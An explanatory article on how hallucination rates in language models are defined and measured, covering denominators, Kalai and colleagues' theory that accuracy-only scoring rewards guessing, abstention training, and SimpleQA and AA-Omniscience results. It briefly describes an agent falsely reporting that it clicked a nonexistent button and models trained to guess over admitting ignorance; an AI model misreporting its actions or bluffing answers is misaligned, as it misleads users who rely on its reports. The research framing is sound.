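# How often language models are plainly wrong, and how this is measured

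## What counts as a hallucination, and what does a rate count?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Some of what they produce is plainly wrong. This is usually called hallucination, meaning output presented as true that is false or not supported by the source it is supposed to report. The hallucination rates that developers and researchers publish for new models range from under 1% to over 80%. Part of that spread reflects real differences between models, but a good deal of it comes from differences in what people count as an error and what they divide that count by.

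A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The process then repeats with the longer text. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's account of some bugs that affected Claude in the summer of 2025, the software considers only the most likely tokens to avoid nonsense, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability.

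Nothing in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. The probabilities come from training on huge amounts of text, and as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, that text doesn't label statements as true or false. Spelling and closing brackets follow regular patterns, so large models rarely get them wrong. But a pet's birthday follows no pattern, and if the model hasn't learned the date in training, a wrong date reads just as fluently as the right one. Later stages of training reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

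### Kinds of plainly wrong output

The simplest kind of hallucination is a false fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A model can also describe something that doesn't exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse and described its collection of novels, though there is no such shop.

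A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts or goes beyond a document that the user supplied or the model cites, whether or not the statement is true. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) make up a news story in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A summary of the story gives the correct revenue but says the company exceeded expectations. Faithfulness errors are worth distinguishing from false facts because a model can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding the other. In *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues scored 37 Chinese and American models on both and found that most were better at staying faithful to a text than at getting facts right.

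An invented citation refers to a work that does not exist. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT invented "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", a plausible title for the field. The other two chatbots invented different titles and wrongly placed him at Harvard and MIT. The same error does more damage in a legal brief. In 2023 a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare one, and most of the cases in it did not exist.

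Models also increasingly act as agents, browsing websites or running code for the user, and they can falsely report what they did. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent replies that it will now click Submit to complete the payment. If it then reports that it clicked Submit, that report is false.

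Gibberish is plainly wrong output, but it is not a hallucination, because it asserts nothing that a reader could believe. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so they set nonsense aside, and they note that the best current models rarely produce it. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began sending some users long strings of nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reproduced an apology containing the phrase "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the problem to a bug in the step that picks the numbers standing for tokens. One of the Claude bugs of 2025 had a milder effect, inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

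### What stays out, and where the borders are unclear

Disputed opinions do not count as errors, because no answer key settles them. Answers that were correct when the model's training data ended do not count either. Bang and colleagues describe a model with data up to September 2023 that answers Tokyo 2021 when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games, but the model did not make it up.

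Failed attempts at hard problems, such as a proof that breaks down halfway, also don't count as hallucinations here. Liu and colleagues likewise use the word only for a wrong picture of the world, not for a bad plan based on a right one. But Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, counted arithmetic errors as hallucinations when they labelled 800 answers from real 2023 chats. They found hallucinations in 251 answers (31%), with the highest rate (60%) on mathematics and number problems. Their total also includes 85 answers that conflicted with the user's request, such as a general introduction to amphetamine in reply to a question about how to make it. Without those 85, the rate is 21%.

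Some cases are hard to place under any definition. Suppose a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues, whose example this is, expect a researcher on summarisation to call that a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering to disagree. Their remedy is to make every tester state three things in advance:

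- what serves as the truth (a document, a database, the real world)
- how much of it the model can see
- which source wins when two conflict

An answer then contains a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that standard. This definition makes the choice of standard visible but doesn't settle it. The Holmes answer is both a faithfulness error and a true statement. The same is true of an example in *HalluLens*, where a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the model, asked what the document states, answers Paris.

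Whether to count falsehoods that the model learned from its training text as hallucinations is more contentious. Bang and colleagues exclude them. They define a hallucination as a departure from the training data or the user's input, and treat correctness about the world as a separate matter, "factuality". The distinction helps developers work out what to repair. But a user who is told a popular misconception as fact is misinformed either way, so a count of wrong answers should include it.

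Some other errors are also hard to classify. In all ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues class this as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt, but one could equally call it a failure of reasoning. Imprecise answers are also hard to classify. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, includes a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" is graded "partially correct", neither right nor wrong.

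*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition of hallucination shapes what a test measures. People also apply the same definition differently. Ren and colleagues had three trained annotators independently label the same 200 conversations. The annotators' agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A gap of a few points between two hand-labelled rates may therefore reflect differences between labellers as much as differences between models.

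### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text, and spread to almost any false output. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, and language models perceive nothing. They prefer "confabulation", though they concede that fewer people understand the word. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that in psychiatry it means a false memory that fills a gap, without any intention to deceive. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term more narrowly for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change between runs on identical instructions, which excludes a misconception that the model repeats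 every time.

Others argue for "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* rejects all three words because each attributes to the software something it lacks, whether perception, belief or intention. The objections to "hallucination" are fair, but it is the word used for nearly every published rate, and a better one would not solve the problem of counting.

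### What to divide by

Suppose two models take a closed-book test of 100 questions, which they must answer from memory, without documents or web search. Each question has a single right answer. A model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain, either by giving no specific answer or by replying that it does not know. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B gets 40 right and 6 wrong and abstains on 54.

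| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 40% |
| Errors per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 6% |
| Errors per attempted answer | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 33% | 13% |
| Guess rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 75% | 10% |
| Right minus wrong | per 100 questions | 30 | 34 |

A has clearly higher accuracy than B. But it makes five times as many errors per question and about two and a half times as many per attempted answer, and its guess rate is seven and a half times as high. All of these figures come from the same 200 answers.

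Which rate to use depends on what one wants to know. Errors per question is how often someone asking questions like these would get a wrong answer. Errors per attempted answer is more useful to someone who already has an answer and is deciding whether to trust it. The guess rate is the share of questions the model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It is easy to misread because it does not measure how often the model lacks the right answer. A model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and answers the last one wrong has a guess rate of 100%.

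Artificial Analysis publishes the guess rate under the name "hallucination rate". Its version counts partially correct answers in the denominator but not the numerator, which lowers the figure a little. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the errors per question. For A, 75% of 40 is 30. Jackson and colleagues gave one version of OpenAI's GPT-5 a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39% on deliberately hard questions, so it was wrong on roughly 49 questions in 100, not 81.

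OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for errors per question. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. OpenAI's rates are thus 75% and 26%. The Artificial Analysis formula would give 99% and 33%, and errors per attempted answer would be 76% and 54%. The newer model has the lower rate on all three measures, but more than half of the answers it attempts are still wrong.

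Right minus wrong, which Artificial Analysis uses for its main index, combines knowledge and restraint in one number by deducting a point for every error. The size of the deduction is a judgement about how bad errors are, and it can decide the ranking. A and B tie when the deduction is five sixths of a point, and B ranks higher when it is larger. At three points per error, A scores −30 and B scores 22. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the index's odd property that a model that abstained from every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested.

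### Claims, answers and conversations

A short question has one answer, but a biography or a page of medical advice contains dozens of separate claims, so its errors can be counted in two ways. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are wrong. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error of the kind counted. If 1% of claims are wrong, independently of one another, the chance that an answer with 20 claims contains an error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The chance is 5% with five claims and 63% with 100.

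The length of an answer therefore matters a great deal, and so does how readily a model makes claims. In the system card for o3 (the report on tests and safety published with the model), OpenAI noted that o3 tended to make more claims than its predecessor, o1, and so made more correct claims and more false ones.

*Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, gives both kinds of rate for production traffic, meaning real conversations between users and a deployed product. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained an error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The newer model's error rate was therefore 65% lower when counted by claim and 78% lower when counted by response.

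For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of answers contained a "major" incorrect claim. Answers contained about seven and a half claims on average, so if each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of answers of that length would contain an error. The response-level rate is probably much lower mainly because it counts only major incorrect claims, while the claim-level rate counts all of them. Errors may also cluster in the same answers, which would lower the response-level rate further.

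Hallucinations do bunch together at the level of whole conversations. Ren and colleagues labelled 800 answers from 400 conversations of two answers each. They found hallucinations in 31% of the answers, and 41% of the conversations had at least one, compared with the 53% expected if errors were independent. Both answers were wrong in 88 conversations, where chance would have produced about 39, so a user who had received one bad answer was considerably more likely than average to receive another.

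## Why do models guess when they could say they do not know?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. The best-known explanation for this behaviour comes from the 2025 OpenAI paper that reported the example. According to the paper, pretraining a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text leads it to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true. Later stages of training, together called post-training, could in principle correct this, but the paper argues that they don't because developers judge their models by tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

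### Errors from error-free text

The first part extends a result that Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts text should treat such a sentence as fairly likely, because people often write similar ones. But a model that generates text from the same probabilities will make up claims about what people ate, and nearly all of them will be false.

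The result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Some of the facts in real text will always be new to the model. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share as about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If you take one document out of the training data at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is the share of facts that appear only once, and the next document someone writes has about the same chance of containing a new fact. A calibrated model therefore has to reserve about that much probability for facts it has never seen. It can't distinguish these from unseen falsehoods, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly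 all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods.

The 2025 paper takes a more general route, which also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. It compares generating statements with the easier-looking task of sorting them. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from real text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. A model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

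error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of real text above it.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. The first is an error above the cut-off. Each such error makes up 1/(2E) of the pile, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, which is more than twice its share. The second is a valid statement below the cut-off. A calibrated model gives everything below the cut-off about as much total probability as real text does. The valid statements there each have a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E of that total, and the rest falls on errors.

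If a person's birthday was not in the training data, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 possible errors, so the cut-off is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The model therefore labels every date invalid, which is correct for the false half of the examples and wrong for the true half, so its sorting error rate is 50%. The bound is then 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

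The bound holds for any architecture. It assumes the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the text does contain them. The bound is only informative when V/E and δ are small. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cut-off would improve the model's predictions, further training would make that change.

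For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem subtracts three terms from this rate: δ, 2/364 (for birthdays), and a statistical margin of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The last two terms lower the 20% bound to about 19% with a billion training examples and to under 8% with a million.

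Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But titles of books and papers also tend to appear repeatedly, and models have often invented those. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" also has little to do with rare facts. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers), spells the word out first and counts correctly.

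### Does the bound apply to finished products?

The theorem doesn't apply directly to chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 2025 paper has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because it would be badly calibrated as a model of language. Post-training also makes real models somewhat less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and noticeably less well after post-training. ChatGPT's error rate therefore can't be inferred from a singleton rate, especially when ChatGPT can search the web.

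Some researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. In one sense this is trivially true. Kalai and Vempala note that a model which gives every possible string some probability will sometimes produce a false one, so what matters is how often it does. OpenAI replies that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, although their accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A program that answers only from a database avoids errors by refusing almost everything. Theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, among others, suggests that a model which goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or miss part of the range of valid ones.

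The theory is also limited by what it counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines a fact as anything that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, whether or not the statement is true. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. The bound therefore doesn't measure the additional errors a model makes when it repeats popular misconceptions from its training text.

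### Why a guess never scores worse

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a birthday is right one time in 365. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would gain about three points and give about 997 false dates.

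Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations.

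In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The table gives their scores per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses no points, one point or three points.

| Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Abstaining every time |
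|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 point | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 points | −201 | −56 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than the other model. If each error loses more than about 0.04 points, the other model scores higher. If each error loses a full point, both score lower than a model that never answers.

GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy doesn't mean that it knows less than the older o4-mini. In a rerun for the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make a best guess, since only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, but GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of its additional answers was right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

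Kalai and colleagues argue that leaderboards influence model behaviour because developers choose data, architectures and training methods by their effect on scores. This is plausible, but they don't test it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that right-or-wrong rewards in training lead models to guess. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Before training, the model abstained on about 15% of the questions in CRAG, a factual benchmark, when it had to answer from memory. After training with right-or-wrong rewards, it abstained on none. Its right answers rose from 40.1% to 42.8% and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 57.2%.

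### Putting a price on errors

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average gain from answering is above zero only if p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For a threshold of 0.75, the deduction for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 and should abstain. The 2025 paper misprints this deduction as two points, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

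Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, and the AA-Omniscience knowledge test does too. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They also propose building such thresholds into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence beside hundreds of accuracy scores. They concede that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so tests without one are closer to real use.

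The 2026 paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On the ordinary version of the test, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When each question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tried, including zero.

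The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not nearly enough. With deductions of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found even less response among 11 leading models, which were told that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models typically abstained on under 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Part of the difference could be that these tests covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, where a model may be more confident than on SimpleQA's obscure facts.

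### Training models to abstain, and what it costs

Training with the penalty works better. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On CRAG questions with retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training with right-or-wrong rewards instead produced about four more right answers per 100 questions (60.3%), but about 20 more wrong ones (39.5%).

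The usual objection to penalizing wrong answers is that a model that abstains more is less useful, and this is a real problem at higher penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. Without a penalty, it got 88.6% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. A one-point penalty nearly halved the wrong answers, to 6.25%, and lowered the right ones by only one percentage point, to 87.6%. A ten-point penalty reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a 20-point penalty abstained every time.

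*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable trade-off on medical exam questions. When Qwen-3-4B received a small positive reward for abstaining, its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, the score per 100 questions rises from 35 to about 38, which is hardly an improvement on a test set of only about 100 questions. If an error loses three points, the score rises from −30 to 17. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies by use.

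Jha and colleagues also found that the reward can be hard to tune. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on 7% of the medical questions when abstaining scored −0.25 points, on 78% when it scored 0 and on all of them when it scored 0.3. On open-ended mathematics, the same model almost never abstained before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward and the rate stayed at zero. Showing it examples answered with "I don't know" before this training did get it to abstain, but its share of right answers fell from about 50% to 35%.

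When a model abstains, the software can pass the question to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each mathematics problem first to their most cautious model and, after each abstention, to a less cautious one. This method reached 90.0% accuracy, slightly better than the model trained without a penalty, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem.

That arrangement needs a separate model for each penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes averaging the reward over all thresholds instead. The model states its confidence with each answer and receives the highest average reward when that confidence equals its real chance of being right. Users can then apply their own threshold.

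Kalai and colleagues' proposal requires a single model that adjusts its behavior to the confidence threshold in the prompt. An earlier attempt to train one had failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the differences by the spread of rewards within the group. If a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, the division gives the same result whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine, so the model gets almost no signal about the threshold. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter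 model's abstentions rose from about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% required at the highest threshold.

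## How often do models give wrong facts from memory?

Closed-book tests measure how much a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. An AI grader (a language model that judges another model's answers) usually checks the replies against an answer key, since replies can express the same date or name in different ways. Models also answer from memory in ordinary use. ChatGPT can search the web by default, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), many requests from other companies' software don't use search.

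### SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of questions written by people, in 2024. The GPT-5 system card gives SimpleQA results without web access for two pairs of models. The fast model gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3. In the table, abstentions are the questions left after counting right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
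|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |

Out of every 100 questions, the GPT-5 models answered only one or two more correctly than their predecessors. They gave five or six fewer wrong answers, mostly because they abstained more often. Even gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 40% of all the questions and 42% of those it attempted. OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 as slight.

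Researchers still use SimpleQA, and scores have risen since then, to about 71% for Gemini 3 Pro in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper. But the test's questions and answers are public and can end up in training data. Artificial Analysis has its own closed-book test, AA-Omniscience. The results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, links to about 40 tests that the firm runs or has run, and SimpleQA isn't one of them.

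### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains because they account for 44% of US wages, and because people who work in them need exact facts and increasingly use language models.

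An AI agent that runs on GPT-5 writes the questions. It takes facts from the latest versions of official documentation and other well-recognised sources, and turns them into questions with a short, exact answer such as a name, date or number. It filters out questions that are too similar, too easy or ambiguous, and it can also rewrite them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited, because that tests knowledge of a document rather than of Python. People only review and validate the result. Jackson and colleagues checked the difficulty by trying every question on models from many companies. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first became public in 2025, so a model with slightly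 older training data isn't at much of a disadvantage.

The model is instructed to reply with just the answer, and to make it clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. An AI grader marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas case from 1963. The answer is Faulkner County, so "Polk County" is incorrect. Another asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. If a model replies that it doesn't know but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader counts this as not attempted, even though Ginet is the correct answer.

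Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the first grading model because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two other models did. Some examples in its instructions are odd. In one, 1.75 is an acceptable height for a man who is 1.73 metres tall. In another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key has 28 million, although an earlier instruction accepts 100.2 million for 100 million. Such cases are probably too rare to change a score much, and the same instructions apply to every model. Ten repeated runs on a sample of models gave almost identical scores, so chance matters little too.

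The test produces three main figures. If c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, a is the number of abstentions and N is the number of questions, then:

accuracy = c / N

guess rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The net score, which the firm first called the Omniscience Index, builds on a suggestion in the original SimpleQA paper to deduct points for wrong answers. It is above zero only if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The accuracy and either of the other two figures give the share of all questions that a model gets wrong:

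share wrong = guess rate × (1 − accuracy) = accuracy − net score / 100

### Results on the first version

Jackson and colleagues found at the launch that 33 of the 36 models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Opus 4.1 scored highest, with a net score of only 4.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest guess rate, 26%, but it got only 16% of all the questions right and about 22% wrong.

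The table shows some of the leading models from the next ten months. The label in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The share of wrong answers comes from the formula above, and rounding can make the figures in a row off by a point.

| Model | Tested | Right | Guess rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
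| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 53% | 88% | 41% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sep 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |

Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its guess rate was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It led because its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous record holder.

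GPT-5.5 raised the accuracy record to 57% in April 2026, again with a very high guess rate. When it didn't answer correctly, it abstained or gave a partial answer only about one time in seven. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) puts its guess rate at 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. GPT-5.5's net score was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, mostly because it gave more correct answers and only slightly because it guessed less.

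Some companies have sharply lowered the guess rate from one model to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 points below Gemini 3 Pro's. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a later drop at OpenAI, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which followed it in September. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher, so it wasn't simply refusing questions that Sol could answer.

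Anthropic's models, by contrast, guessed more often in the summer, and their net scores did not fall. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its guess rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Right and wrong answers each rose by just under two per 100 questions, so the net score stayed at 43. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 had a guess rate of 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's, and a net score 7 points higher.

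### Version 1.1 and the current models

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy for current models, along with the 600 it had published in 2025. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna.

Dropping easy questions lowers a model's accuracy but not its guess rate, which is calculated only from questions the model got wrong or abstained on. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Removing 20 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 50%, but its guess rate stays at 50%. The new and corrected questions can change both figures.

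The firm therefore warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, though in practice they are close. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that net scores were 2 points lower on average on the new version, with a median difference of 0.6 points. The rise from 43 for Fable 5.1 to 67 for Fable 5.2 is far too large to be due to the new questions. But GPT-6 Astra's guess rate of 51% was measured on the old version and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on the new one, so the difference isn't good evidence that the newer model guesses more.

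These are the latest figures for five leading models, all on version 1.1:

| Model | Effort | Guess rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | about 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | 12–20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | at most 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% | at most 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | 2–4% |

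Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Out of every 100 questions, it got 79 right and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9. Its guess rate is the 12 wrong answers divided by the 21 questions it didn't get right, or about 57%, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Lower effort makes little difference. At the "high" setting, two steps below the maximum, the model got 77% right and 13% wrong.

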